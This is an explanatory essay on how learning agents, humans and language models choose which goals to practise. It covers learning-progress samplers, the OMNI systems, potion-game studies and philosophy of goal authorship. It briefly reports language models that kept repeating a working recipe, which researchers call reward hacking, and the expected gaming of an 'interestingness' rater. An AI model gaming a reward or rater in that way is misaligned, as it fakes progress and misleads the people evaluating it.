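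The curriculum cannot change where the agent starts, so maximising this sum is the same as maximising the weighted improvement over training, which is the sum of the improvements at each step. Learning progress is therefore a good candidate for the quantity to follow, because any lasting progress on a goal with weight adds to the final result.

The trouble is that a sampler usually compares goals one at a time and looks only one step ahead. According to the analysis, practising the goal with the most expected progress is guaranteed to be optimal under three conditions:

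1. All goals have the same weight.
2. Practising one goal has no immediate effect on performance at any other.
3. Practice now does not change how much progress later practice will bring.

The guarantee also assumes that the sampler ranks the goals correctly by expected progress, which is difficult when past scores are noisy.

### What happens when a condition fails

Unequal weights are the easiest problem to fix if somebody supplies the weights, because the sampler can multiply each goal's expected progress by its weight. For example, a goal with a weight of 3 that gains 0.05 per unit of practice has a weighted gain of 0.15, while a goal with a weight of 1 that gains 0.10 has a weighted gain of 0.10. A sampler without the weights would practise the second goal and gain a third less value at that step.

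When one neural network learns all the goals, practising one often changes performance on others. Suppose a unit of practice on goal X raises performance on X by 0.10 and affects no other goal, while a unit on Y raises performance on Y by 0.05 and on five other goals by 0.02 each. If all goals count equally, practising Y yields a total gain of 0.15 and practising X only 0.10, but a sampler that counts only a goal's own progress samples X more often. Practice can also lower performance on other goals, as with the Minecraft agent that forgot its underground skills while it practised on the surface.

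Practice also changes what the agent can learn next. Read strictly, the condition about later learning excludes even a learning curve that flattens, since each unit of practice reduces the progress still available on that goal. But if the goals are independent and every curve only flattens, practising the goal with the steepest curve at each step still gives the highest total progress. The rule goes wrong when the agent improves at a goal slowly at first and quickly later, or when it cannot progress on one goal until it has learned another.

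Without any of the three conditions, the value of practising *m* now has three parts:

value = *w*(*m*) × LP(*m* | *m*) + Σ *w*(*m*′) × LP(*m*′ | *m*) + expected weighted progress from all later practice

LP(*m*′ | *m*) is the progress on *m*′ from practising *m*, and the sum covers all the other goals. Most samplers estimate only the progress in the first part. The last part is the hardest to estimate because it depends on every later decision. An experimenter could measure it by training the agent many times with different curricula, but that would take far more computation than the single training run the curriculum is meant to improve.

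### Ten units of practice

The missing parts can matter a lot. In a small example, an agent has ten units of practice and three goals, and its performance on each goal starts at 0.

- A gains 0.05 per unit for four units and then stops improving.
- B gains 0.10 per unit.
- C gains nothing until the agent has finished those four units on A. It then gains 0.20 per unit, up to a maximum of 1.

If the agent always practises the goal with the fastest progress, it gives all ten units to B. It could instead give four units to A, five to C and the last one to B.

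| Plan | Final A | Final B | Final C | Total with equal weights | Total if B has weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B throughout | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| A, then C, then B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

With equal weights, following progress leaves the agent 0.3 worse off, because the rule does not account for A making C learnable. But if B has a weight of 5, practising B throughout is much better. The two plans tie when B's weight is 4/3.

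The agent and its learning curves are identical in both cases, so a sampler that uses only progress makes the same choices whether those choices turn out well or badly. Before practice begins, its records contain no evidence that A leads to C or that B matters more than the other two.

The best plan also depends on how much time is left. With equal weights and six units of practice, both plans give 0.6, and with fewer than six the agent should stay with B. Even if a sampler encoded that A leads to C, it could not distinguish these cases without information about the length of training.

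Most real samplers sometimes choose goals other than the top one. With the usual mixture of 80% proportional and 20% random draws, A would get a third of the practice, so the agent might unlock C by chance. But finishing A would take 12 units on average, and the agent has only 10.

Multiplying progress by weight does not solve the problem either. Suppose C is the only goal with any weight. A and B then score zero because they have no weight, and C scores zero because the agent is making no progress on it. The weighted rule gives the agent no reason to practise A, although practising A is the only way to reach C.

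### Testing foresight in Craftax

Pappalardo and colleagues created many situations like this in Craftax, where the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights creatures on nine successive floors. The 256 goals range from seeing a cow to reaching the last floor. The agent earns a reward of 1 for achieving its current goal and nothing for partial progress or any other goal.

In one series of experiments, a single target goal had all the weight, and the other 255 goals were available only for practice. The ordinary ALP sampler in these tests scored each goal by multiplying the square root of its ALP by its weight. Until the agent made progress on the target, every goal scored zero and the sampler chose at random.

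To supply some foresight, the researchers used a language model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, before training. For every ordered pair of goals, the model predicted whether learning the first would improve performance on the second or make later practice on it more productive. The researchers repeated this five times, with the goals in different orders. The strength of the link from one goal to another is the share of the five runs that included it.

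The sampler uses these links to compute each goal's *downstream potential*. For every goal that the agent has not yet mastered, it finds the strongest route of one or two links to that goal and multiplies the route's strength by that goal's weight, and by 0.3 for each link so that longer routes count for less. It then adds up the results. Suppose holding 64 pieces of wood is the only goal with weight, and all five rounds link 32 pieces to 64 and 16 to 32, but never 16 directly to 64. Holding 32 pieces then has a downstream potential of 0.3, and holding 16 has 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

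The new score is

score = √ALP × (weight + downstream potential)

after a rescaling that makes the two terms comparable. A goal with no weight can now earn practice if the agent is improving at it and it seems likely to help with the target. Measured progress still matters, but the language model's links affect how much that progress counts. A tenth of the draws also went to goals with little or no success that the agent seemed ready to learn, which is the use of language models described in connection with MAGELLAN.

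The table compares average success rates at the end of training, with five runs per method. Each run lasted about 1.5 billion steps for the single targets and 3 billion for the full set.

| Objective | ALP | ALP with the language model's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the Dungeon, the first floor below ground | 2% | 44% |
| Hold 64 pieces of wood at once | 0% | 17% |
| Place a furnace | 0% | 79% |
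| All 256 goals equally, for an agent that can reuse learned skills | 25.5% | 31.3% |

On a fourth target, defeating a skeleton, both methods ended at a similar level, but the agent with the language model's estimates reached 50% success earlier in every pair of runs. Practising only the target did worst, with no success on any of the four at the end, because an untrained agent almost never earns the reward by chance. To make a furnace, for example, it needs wood for a crafting table and a pickaxe, and then needs the pickaxe to mine stone.

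Most of the improvement came from downstream potential. No method without it had any success on the wood or furnace target by the end. In the best run on the wood target, the sampler concentrated on smaller amounts of wood while success at the 64-piece target was still zero, then moved to that target once the agent could reliably collect the smaller amounts.

These figures warrant caution. On the Dungeon target, the standard deviation across the five runs was about 27 percentage points. The researchers dropped two other targets, seeing an orc soldier and obtaining a stone sword, because no method succeeded in a trial run. They included the trial runs for the remaining four targets in the final averages. Some of the benefit also remained when they scrambled which goals the links connected. In the successful scrambled runs on the Dungeon and furnace targets, the links still happened to favour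 a useful prerequisite.

The comparison may also have been unfair to ordinary ALP, because a weight of zero prevented it from favouring any of the practice goals. The researchers therefore ran it again with half the weight on the target and the other half spread over the remaining goals. ALP then learned to defeat skeletons faster, though still more slowly than the full method. It did worse on the Dungeon than before and still failed with wood and the furnace. Rewarding progress on every goal evidently did not make up for the lack of information about what that progress would lead to.

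Ordinary ALP did much better when all 256 goals had equal weight, outperforming both random sampling and a sampler that favoured intermediate difficulty. For an agent limited to the game's basic actions, the language model's estimates made some learning happen earlier but made little difference by the end, and both methods achieved about 94% of the goals that either achieved. The gain was larger for an agent that could use skills it had learned for other goals. That agent had some success on 41.3% of the goals, compared with 31.6% under ordinary ALP. Foresight seems to help more when the agent can directly use what it learns from one goal to achieve another.

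### The uniform objective

Equal weights are the usual choice in this field, and the experiments with ALP-GMM and MAGELLAN both used them. Using equal weights still involves a judgement about what matters, because the result depends on how the designer lists the goals.

In Craftax, 56 of the 256 goals require the agent to hold a certain number of items. Seven of these are for wood, with thresholds from 1 to 64, and only one is for a bow. Under equal weights, wood therefore counts seven times as much as the bow. If the researchers had used only two thresholds for wood, it would have counted twice as much in the same game.

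The imbalance in Little-Zoo is greater. Of its 4,992 achievable goals, 4,000 are to grasp something. An agent that could grasp every object and grow nothing would reach 80% of the highest possible average, so the success rates for each category, which Gaven and colleagues also reported, are more informative than the average alone.

Continuous spaces have the same problem. A designer can describe tracks by stump height or by the square of that height, and neither description is neutral. If heights range from 0 to 3 and all heights count equally, the tracks with stumps below 1.5 have half the total weight. If all squares count equally instead, these same tracks have a quarter of the weight.

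### Learnable but pointless goals

The problem grows when the number of goals is unlimited. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) argues that an agent in a rich environment will always have countless tasks that it can learn but that are not worth learning. Its example is an agent that keeps rearranging silverware into slightly new configurations. Each arrangement may offer some progress, so a progress-based sampler could keep selecting such tasks indefinitely.

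A new arrangement distracts the agent only if it still takes some learning. If it is so similar to the old ones that the agent can already manage it, its success rate starts high and there is little progress to make the sampler choose it. But there may be an unlimited supply of arrangements that do take some learning, especially if the agent does not generalise well.

Zhang and colleagues doubt that a formula for novelty or diversity would help, because agents tend to satisfy such measures in trivial ways. They propose using a language model to judge which tasks are interesting, roughly meaning worthwhile and sufficiently new. They reason that people often write about what they find interesting or boring, so a model trained on large amounts of human text should have learned these judgements. They call the approach OMNI (Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness).

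OMNI starts from the progress-based sampler that Kanitscheider and colleagues used in Minecraft, with a correction for tasks that random actions sometimes achieve. It then sorts the tasks in rounds:

1. It takes the task with the highest success rate among those not yet sorted and labels it interesting.
2. The language model judges which of the remaining tasks are boring, given the tasks already labelled interesting.
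3. The process repeats until every task has a label.
4. The sampler multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001 and converts the results into probabilities.

For instance, if the agent is best at collecting wood, that task becomes interesting, and the model may label collecting two to ten pieces as boring. The next task might then be placing a table. If the agent makes equal progress on one interesting task and ten boring ones, the interesting task gets about 9% of the practice without the labels and 99% with them.

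OMNI's label and a goal weight both multiply progress, but they mean different things. A goal weight expresses how much achieving the goal matters to whoever judges the curriculum, while the label depends partly on what else the agent can do. For example, someone who needs firewood has good reason to prefer ten pieces to one, even if collecting the tenth is no more interesting than collecting the first.

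In the Craftax wood task, for example, only holding 64 pieces counted, and the successful agents reached that target by practising with smaller amounts. A filter that excluded different amounts of wood as boring repetitions would have removed most of the practice those agents relied on.

### What the filter improved

Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI in three simulated environments, with ten runs per method. In Crafter, a simpler relative of Craftax, they selected 15 tasks as interesting, then added 90 boring ones, such as collecting several pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 that the agent always failed. BabyAI is a grid world with 1,364 tasks, each made up of one to five instructions, such as picking up an object and then opening a door. AI2-THOR is a realistic simulated kitchen with no fixed list of tasks. The table shows the median number of tasks learned. A task counts as learned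 if the agent's success rate is at least 20% in Crafter and BabyAI, or above 60% in AI2-THOR.

| Tasks learned | Random sampling | LP | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, 15 interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter, interesting and boring tasks together | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In the second row, OMNI also came out ahead when the boring tasks counted as much as the interesting ones, even though it gave the boring ones very little practice. Knowing which tasks matter more can't explain that advantage, because they all matter equally there. More likely, skills carried over from the interesting tasks to the boring ones. To make an advanced tool in Crafter, the agent has to collect several materials, often more than once, so it also gets better at the repetitive tasks. In this experiment, the interestingness labels seem to have worked partly as a rough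 guide to which tasks build skills that help with others.

The AI2-THOR result is weaker evidence about interestingness. GPT-4 invented new tasks for OMNI that were meant to be both interesting and learnable, while the comparison sampler received randomly generated tasks, most of which were too hard. The researchers also tested each method only on tasks it had sampled.

Another experiment showed that the language model can misjudge which tasks are worth practising when it isn't told about the agent's limitations. The researchers added synonyms for the Crafter tasks, so that "gather wood" had the same success condition as "collect wood". The model labelled the synonyms boring, which would be sensible for a human reader, but this agent had no prior knowledge of English and had to learn each phrase separately. OMNI learned 307 tasks, hardly more than the 302 learned with LP alone. After the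 researchers explained the agent's limitation in the prompt, the number rose to 393.

### From choosing tasks to writing them

The successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), removes the fixed list of tasks. It uses language models to describe new tasks and write the code for each one, including the simulated world, the reward and a test of success. Faldor and colleagues worry about the same endless variations, such as kicking a ball into a goal from slightly different positions.

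The system keeps an archive of tasks that its agents have learned or failed. It shows a language model several similar tasks from the archive and asks for a new one that is interesting and neither too easy nor too hard. Another model turns the description into code. The system then compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it seems uninteresting. Otherwise, an agent trains on the task, starting from the skills learned on a similar one. If the agent fails, the system can modify the task and try again.

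In one run, after agents had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, the system combined the two into a harder bridge, which an agent also learned to cross. When an agent failed on terrain with obstacles, the system produced a version with fewer of them. Agents in that run learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, while the interestingness check rejected one more. These counts rely on success tests that the language model wrote, which agreed with human judgements 72.7% of the time in a study with 50 participants.

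Faldor and colleagues also ran the system for 200 rounds without training any agents, assuming that every task could be learned. Starting from three simple tasks, it produced tasks involving moving platforms, levers and deliveries of objects. Over three such runs, the tasks were significantly more diverse than those from a version without the interestingness instructions and check.

The researchers labelled that reduced version "Learning Progress Only", but it was the same language-model system without the requests for interesting tasks, and it did not measure learning progress as the samplers in earlier sections do. We therefore can't tell from the comparison how OMNI-EPIC would fare against a sampler like MAGELLAN. The researchers leave prioritising its tasks by measured progress to future work.

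Their other main measure counts the tasks the system created and solved that a language model also considered interesting. OMNI-EPIC scored significantly higher on this measure over five runs with real training. This is weaker evidence than the gain in diversity, because OMNI-EPIC had selected its tasks by a similar judgement, while the diversity result relied on a separate measure of how much the tasks differed.

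### Borrowed judgement and broad competence

One reply to OMNI is that it borrows its judgement of what is interesting from people, which is true, as its name indicates. Some of that judgement comes directly from the prompts, not just from training on human text. The Crafter prompt included three worked examples that marked repetitions of a task the agent could already do as uninteresting, and the BabyAI prompt gave similar examples for recombined instructions. Zhang and colleagues found that OMNI did almost as well as a sampler with hand-made labels, which shows that the language model could reproduce their own classification with some help.

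The Crafter results suggest that the borrowed judgement was useful, but it does not make learning progress a better measure of worth. It adds a separate criterion from another source, which may have its own faults. The researchers expect that a system trained to produce tasks the model rates as interesting would eventually produce uninteresting tasks that still get that rating. They propose regular feedback from people as a remedy.

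The opposite reply is that an agent may not need to judge worth at all. If no one knows which skills will matter later, broad competence is a reasonable aim. The BabyAI prompt also asked for a wide range of skills that would prepare the agent for new requests or other environments. Pappalardo designed ULEE for a similar purpose.

We can state this argument in terms of the weighted objective. If the weights are unknown while the agent trains, the expected value of the curriculum for a given set of final performances is

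Σ E[*w*(*m*)] *P*(*m*)

where E[*w*(*m*)] is the expected weight of goal *m*. Only the expected weights matter. If they are all equal, the best curriculum is the one that maximises the plain sum of performances, which is what the uniform objective measures. Equal weights can thus be a sound response to ignorance, even if everyone agrees that some goals will turn out to matter much more than others.

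This argument supports the uniform objective better than it supports following the fastest progress. With equal expected weights, the agent in the earlier example should still practise A and C before B. The argument also still has the problem of how to list the goals. If 1,000 arrangements of silverware each have the same expected weight as learning to cook, then silverware as a whole matters 1,000 times as much as cooking, which is not what people usually mean by broad competence. The aim makes more sense when applied to different *kinds* of skill, but sorting tasks into kinds requires deciding which differences count, and OMNI uses a language model to decide.

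People also usually know something about the future. Someone buying a kitchen robot may not know which meals it will have to prepare, but can be fairly sure that cooking will matter more than rearranging forks.

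## How do people and language models choose what to practise?

Engineers programmed the samplers described so far to follow learning progress. Nobody designed the rule people use to choose, so psychologists have to infer it from behaviour. A common method is to let people switch freely between a few unfamiliar activities and check which formula best predicts their choices.

### Four families of monsters

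*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) analysed the choices of 382 adults who played an online guessing game for a flat fee of one dollar. On each turn, the player picked one of four families of monsters, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked, and found out at once whether the guess was right.

In the easiest family, one visible feature decided the answer. In the second, another feature also varied but made no difference. In the third, the answer depended on two features together. In the fourth, the program set the answer at random, so nobody could learn it. Players spent 15 compulsory turns on each family and then had 250 free turns. The researchers asked 196 players to learn as much as possible about all four families and told them there would be a test. They gave the other 186 no aim beyond finishing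 the turns.

The main model gives each family a utility:

utility = *a* × competence + *b* × LP

Competence is the player's success over the last 15 turns with that family, and LP is the difference in success between the earlier and later parts of those turns. The model assigns a higher probability of being chosen to families with higher utility. The numbers *a* and *b* describe how strongly a player responds to each signal, so they are not goal weights. The researchers estimated them separately for each player and compared this model with others that used only competence, only LP, or neither. They scored the models with Akaike's criterion, which ALP-GMM also uses.

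The model with both signals had the best score for 71% of the players who expected a test and 74% of the others, excluding 17 people who mastered no family. Its average score was 492, compared with 693 for random choice (lower is better). Over 250 turns, a score of 492 means that the model typically gave a probability of about 0.38 to the family the player picked, compared with about 0.36 for each player's best simpler model and 0.25 for random choice. Adding the second signal therefore improved the prediction of any single choice only slightly, but the improvement was consistent enough to be statistically clear.

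The direction of the effect also varied between players. On a normalised scale, *b* averaged only 0.08 without the test and 0.06 with it, with a standard deviation of about 0.64 in both groups. A large share of players must have had negative values, and so tended to avoid families with higher LP. The study is good evidence that LP matters to people's choices, but weaker evidence that people in general seek it out.

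Among players whose choices mainly followed LP, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of players who mainly sought out low scores. Seeking low scores led many players to the random family, where practice doesn't raise scores. But Ten and colleagues grouped the players after the fact, and quick learners make more progress to follow, so LP-seeking may partly result from learning well.

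Asking people to learn everything had mixed effects. Players who expected a test spent 37% of their free turns on the unlearnable family, compared with 23% for the others, but 45% of them mastered all three learnable families, compared with 28% of the others. On average, the instruction changed a preference for high scores into a preference for low ones, but left the response to LP almost unchanged.

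### Staying, switching and an unsettled formula

In the monster game, every turn is a fresh choice. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2022) separated the decision to leave an activity from the decision about where to go next. Participants explored environments containing noisy but learnable sequences of events. They were more likely to stay where they were making more progress. When they moved on, their choice depended on how much progress they expected in the new environment and how novel it looked.

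A later study, *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (2024), looked for both signals in children who played a game with characters that hid in regular patterns. As a group, the children did not get significantly better at predicting the hiding places, although some seem to have learned the patterns. Any progress they could follow must therefore have come from rises and falls in individual children's performance. How well a child learned was unrelated to how often they switched characters or how long they played.

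These studies do not all measure the same thing. *The Curious U* (2025), a review of theories linking knowledge and curiosity, says that LP has no standard formula and that several mechanisms could count as following it. *Why learning progress needs absolute values* (Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi, 2024) argues from machine-learning results that a formula common in this research may be suboptimal, and that using the absolute value would correct it. It also calls for experiments to distinguish the rival definitions. Until someone runs them, the claim that people follow LP covers several possible formulas.

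### Progress that does not show in the score

Someone who tries combinations on a lock fails until the last attempt. The usual measure shows no progress before then, but each failure rules out one combination. In *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Molinaro, Colas and colleagues call this latent learning progress (LLP) and test whether people use it to choose goals.

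In an online game, 175 university students learned to brew six potions. On each of 144 free turns, a student chose a potion, tried a sequence of ingredients, and saw whether the flask filled. Four of the potions needed two ingredients each, and the other two needed four. Some recipes overlapped, so solving one potion could help with another. The students got no reward for learning a recipe. After the free turns, they took a surprise test.

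With four ingredients to choose from, there are 12 possible recipes for a two-ingredient potion and 24 for a four-ingredient one. While a potion is unsolved,

LLP = 1 − (recipes tried ÷ recipes possible)

and LLP drops to 0 once the student has found the recipe. Despite its name, the quantity is the share of the search still to do, so it falls as the student advances. After six failures on a two-ingredient potion it is 0.5, while ordinary LP is still zero. This remaining share bears directly on *future* progress. At the start, an attempt has a 1 in 12 chance of finding the recipe. After six different failures, the chance is 1 in 6.

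The best model combined LLP with performance, and the average student gave both a negative weight. Suppose the weights are −4 for performance and −3 for LLP, close to the averages, and only three potions are on offer. A solved potion has a performance of 1 and an LLP of 0, so its utility is −4. An untouched potion has a utility of −3 and a half-searched one −1.5. The model gives the solved potion a 6% chance of being chosen, the untouched one 17% and the half-searched one 77%. The typical student carried on with a search already under way and moved on after solving the potion.

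Molinaro and colleagues compared five models, all of which included performance. The table gives the average probability that a student's choices came from each model.

| Signals besides performance | Average probability |
|---|---|
| LLP | 0.63 |
| LLP and a preference based on overlapping recipes | 0.22 |
| Ordinary LP | 0.12 |
| A preference based on overlapping recipes | 0.04 |
| None | 0.00 |

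A habit of repeating the last choice could produce similar behaviour, but the ranking did not change when the researchers added a term for repetition. No model included both LP and LLP, so we cannot tell whether LP adds anything once LLP is accounted for. The game also suits LLP unusually well, because feedback is always correct, each potion has one recipe, and the list of possibilities is short. Someone learning to swim has no such list, so a change in performance may be the only sign of progress available.

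A group of eight students did not follow the pattern and kept choosing a few potions they already succeeded at. They brewed the right potion on 67% of their free turns but on only 46% of the test turns, when they could no longer choose.

### Which activity, and why any of them

Both games use activities that nobody cared about beforehand. This is sensible, because a player who already loved chemistry might choose the potions for that reason. But it means the experiments test which of several offered activities a person turns to next, not why a person cares about a field in the first place. The formulas also have no term for how much it matters to know a particular thing, such as what a monster eats.

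In ordinary life the two questions have different answers. A violinist may practise the passage she is improving at fastest, but she probably didn't take up the violin because she was improving at it faster than at chess. The experiments study choices like which passage to practise, so she could use LP to make that choice and still have chosen the instrument for reasons of her own. Molinaro and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, which is that their students picked goals from a menu, whereas people often invent them.

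### Language models in the potion game

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) gave five language models a text version of the potion game and compared their results with those of the 175 students. The models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur, which other researchers had trained on psychology experiments to imitate human choices. Each model played 50 times. The prompt contained the whole history of the game so far, so a model could learn from earlier attempts without changing its weights.

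The students found the right recipe on 40% of their free turns and 64% of the test turns. GPT-5 and Qwen3 did better than the students on the free turns but much worse on the test. They kept using a recipe that worked, so they did poorly when tested on other potions. The researchers call this reward hacking, though the only reward was the message that the potion had worked. The eight students who stuck to their favourites did much the same. Claude did poorly throughout, while Gemini had a nearly perfect test score.

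The models also chose differently:

- The students spread their choices widely, about as evenly as if they had divided them equally among 5.3 of the six potions. All the models except Centaur concentrated more than that, including Gemini.
- The students chose two-ingredient potions 61% of the time. GPT-5, Claude and Qwen3 chose them more often.
- The students repeated their previous potion 54% of the time. Most of the models repeated it more often, but Centaur less.
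- Several models favoured the potion at the top of the list, which has no bearing on learning. The students showed no such preference.
- Many students tried recipes in a fixed order based on the positions of the ingredients, which spares them from remembering every failure. No model did this to a similar extent.

Runs of the same model varied little, but the students differed widely from each other. On a combined measure of goal choice, every model was significantly farther from its nearest student than the students were from their own nearest neighbours.

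Prompting the models to reason step by step raised their success on the free turns and reduced the drop at the test for GPT-5 and Qwen3, but it hardly changed GPT-5's goal choices. Asking the models to act as human participants made little difference. Replacing the potions with acrobatic moves or invented words also made little difference, except that Claude learned much more with the acrobatic moves. The conclusions held in a follow-up where GPT-5.4 played the students' version on screen.

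Molinaro and colleagues did not fit the LP and LLP models to the language models' choices, so their study does not establish what guided those choices. It does rule out the simple explanation that GPT-5 and Qwen3 followed progress. A solved potion offers no further progress of either kind, so a player who followed progress would have left it for an unsolved one.

The researchers take the results as a warning against the assumption, made in systems like OMNI, that language models share human notions of what is interesting. The warning is fair but applies to OMNI only indirectly, because OMNI's language model judges tasks for another agent rather than choosing its own practice. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and Gemini's results suggest that not every language model shows these differences.

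### Thirty hours without a task

In the potion game, a language model could choose only from six goals, but the agent in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* wrote its own. Over several runs without a user, it chose to program a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter and several number checkers. These are standard programming exercises, and the researchers attribute them to the model's training data. The agent explored its files only when the prompt encouraged it to, and it often set itself the same task again if it had not recorded finishing it.

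*Is this machine playing?* tested stronger models in a richer environment. It connected a coding assistant running Claude Opus 4.7 to a body on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent, called Eko, received text descriptions of the scene and could move, jump, and pick up, place and throw things. Thirteen copies started from identical conditions and ran for 30 hours each. The island and the conversation reset every hour, but the agent's notes remained. The agent had no assigned task, reward, curriculum or goal sampler.

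The agents climbed the hills, stacked towers, bowled with the rock, used the ring as a basketball hoop, and arranged cubes into letters and constellations. They also made rules for themselves. One placed eight cubes in a circle and set out to hop around it without touching the ground. Another found that its record of 50 juggling catches depended on throws too short to count, so it cancelled the record and started again under stricter rules.

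Some agents narrowed the range of what they practised. Agent 12 drew a different figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions and never set foot on a raised platform. A language model chose these drawings, even though they are similar to the endless rearranging of silverware that OMNI's language model was supposed to filter out.

### What the agents had learned

To test whether the agents had learned anything from this, the researchers gave them four one-hour tasks and compared them with 13 new agents with empty notes.

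| Task | After 30 hours | New agents |
|---|---|---|
| Build towers five blocks high | 8 of 13 built more than two | 2 of 13 built more than two |
| Put objects on the Spire, the highest point | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire from the ground | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar | Similar |

The model's weights never changed, so the improvement had to come from the notes. The researchers confirmed this by editing the notes. The island starts with enough cubes for only two five-block towers, but throwing the rock hard produces more. When the researchers deleted every mention of this trick from one agent's notes, its average fell from six towers to two, and its results on the other tasks did not change significantly. Notes could also hurt performance. One agent had written that placing blocks was unreliable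 and that towers had to be built by throwing, and it built taller towers after the researchers deleted this.

Six agents discovered that a block flies much higher if the agent throws it while jumping. The researchers had not known about this rule, which another language model had added while writing the simulator's code.

The comparison shows that 30 hours on the island helped, but it doesn't isolate the effect of choosing activities freely. To do that, the researchers would have needed agents that spent the same 30 hours on activities that were assigned, chosen at random, or picked by a progress-based sampler.

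### Where the activities came from

The agents had no assigned task, but each had instructions in a file called SOUL.md, which included "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily" and described the agent as loving to explore and learn. Whenever an agent stopped, it received an automatic message to carry on with whatever it wanted to do. The template for its notes included an optional suggestion to mark unverified entries as hypotheses where useful, and to note what would confirm or refute them. According to the researchers, nothing prompted Eko to experiment. It received no direct request to do so, but the suggestion about hypotheses is a hint in that direction.

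The researchers also ran five agents without SOUL.md and with a shortened system prompt. These runs can test how much the activities depend on telling the agent that it is curious, but a difference could be due to either change. They cannot separate the agent's own contribution from that of its training, because even an uninstructed agent that bowls learned about bowling from human text.

The researchers reply that the agents cannot just have been replaying their training, because the island was new to them and what they learned there improved their later performance. This is convincing for techniques such as the jumping throw but less so for the goals, since Orion, basketball and a heart-shaped memorial are familiar ideas, even if the cubes were unfamiliar. The choice of model also mattered. In the first ten hours, agents based on Opus scored about five times as high as agents based on Haiku,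 a smaller model, on each of four signs of play, although a language model judged those signs.

Selecting goals, following learning progress (LP) and coming up with goals are different things. In the human experiments, people select from offered activities, and LP helps to predict which one they choose. GPT-5 and Qwen3 selected from the same potions as the students but often stayed with ones where no progress was left, so an agent can select goals without following LP. The island agents came up with goals without being given a menu or a measure of progress. By contrast, the reaching arm follows LP but can choose only from the points in its rectangle.

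## What would count as authoring a goal?

The island agents and the students in the potion game both had some part in what they tried to do. Whether that makes them authors depends on what authorship requires. An agent might have to originate the goal, select it for a reason, endorse it, judge it worthwhile or commit to it.

Most of the philosophers who developed these ideas were writing about free will, rational choice or planning, so their accounts must be adapted somewhat to apply to the authorship of goals. On any plausible standard, though, authoring a goal takes more than causing someone to have it. A father who enrols his six-year-old daughter in piano lessons helps cause an aim she may still have thirty years later, but that alone does not make him its author.

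### Producing a new goal

The simplest standard is origination. An agent authors a goal if it produces one that others did not supply. For example, one of the island agents set itself a goal that nobody had listed, hopping around the circle of cubes.

However, someone can supply goals either by listing each one or by writing a rule that defines a range of goals that nobody has looked at individually. English grammar permits countless sentences that no one has written, and we still credit the person who first writes one. Similarly, a goal can be original even if it falls within a range that someone else defined.

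Novelty is also easy to achieve. A program that strings random notes together will soon produce a melody that nobody has tried to play. If the program then makes playing that melody its goal, the goal is new, but only the program's random numbers determined which melody it was.

The standard also fits people poorly. Hardly anyone invents the aims that matter most to them. Surgery existed long before today's surgeons were born, so if authorship required invention, almost none of them would have authored the aim of becoming a surgeon. Origination is about who added a goal to the range of possible goals, which is only one thing we might want to know.

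### Picking and choosing

A person may choose a goal they did not invent, as a surgeon may choose surgery. In "Picking and Choosing" (1977), the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished choosing from picking. By their definition, quoted in Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing*, people choose when they take an option because they prefer it to the others, and pick when they take one despite being indifferent between them.

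Ullmann-Margalit gives the example of a bowl of candies that all look the same to you. You may take only one, and you would rather have one than none. You have a reason to take a candy, but it applies equally to all of them. Choosing requires a reason that favours the option you take over its rivals. The same act can therefore be a choice in one comparison and a pick in another. Someone might choose candy over fruit because she likes sugar, and then pick which candy to take.

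Picking is not irrational. Sunstein points out that it is easier than choosing, and that even government officials sometimes do well to pick. People also pick when the options differ but finding out how is not worth the trouble, as when a tired traveller books the first decent hotel. In *The Concept of Picking*, Stone distinguishes picking from similar ways of deciding, including acting on a hunch, following a brute desire and tossing a coin.

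The standard that an agent authors a goal by choosing it for a reason works well for a student who learns Portuguese instead of Italian because her grandmother lives in Lisbon. It works less well for a student who is equally drawn to the piano and the cello, tosses a coin, and then devotes forty years to the piano. She had no reason to prefer the piano at the start, but it would be strange to deny that playing it became her own aim. Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser themselves suggested that some of our most important decisions may be picks, made without a reason to prefer one option over another.

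The standard can also be too easy to meet. A clerk who has to interview the ten applicants with the highest test scores selects them for a reason, but whoever designed the test decided what would count as a reason. We can say that the clerk chose the applicants, or that the clerk applied someone else's choice. Because the definition refers to *one's* preferences, the options must differ in a way that matters to the one who selects.

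### Endorsement

Harry Frankfurt's "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) offers one account of what makes a motive a person's own. People have desires to do things, such as smoke or go for a run, and also desires about those desires. In *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, Sider defines the *will* as the desire that produces action. A *second-order volition* is a desire for a certain desire to be one's will.

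A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. *Frankfurt's Theory* retells his case of a psychologist who treats drug addicts and would like to feel their craving to understand it. She does not want the craving to lead her to take any of the drug, so her second-order desire is not a second-order volition.

Frankfurt called a being without second-order volitions a *wanton*. A wanton may reason well about how to get what it wants, but it does not care which of its desires moves it. An addict who hates his addiction is not a wanton, because he wants his desire to stay clean to be the one that moves him. When the craving moves him instead, it does so against his second-order volition.

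Applied to goals, this standard implies that an agent partly authors a goal when it wants that goal to direct its actions. This explains why the addict can pursue the drug skillfully and still disown the pursuit. Under the same standard, people can make a goal their own long after someone else gave it to them, as when an adult embraces the craft her parents made her learn.

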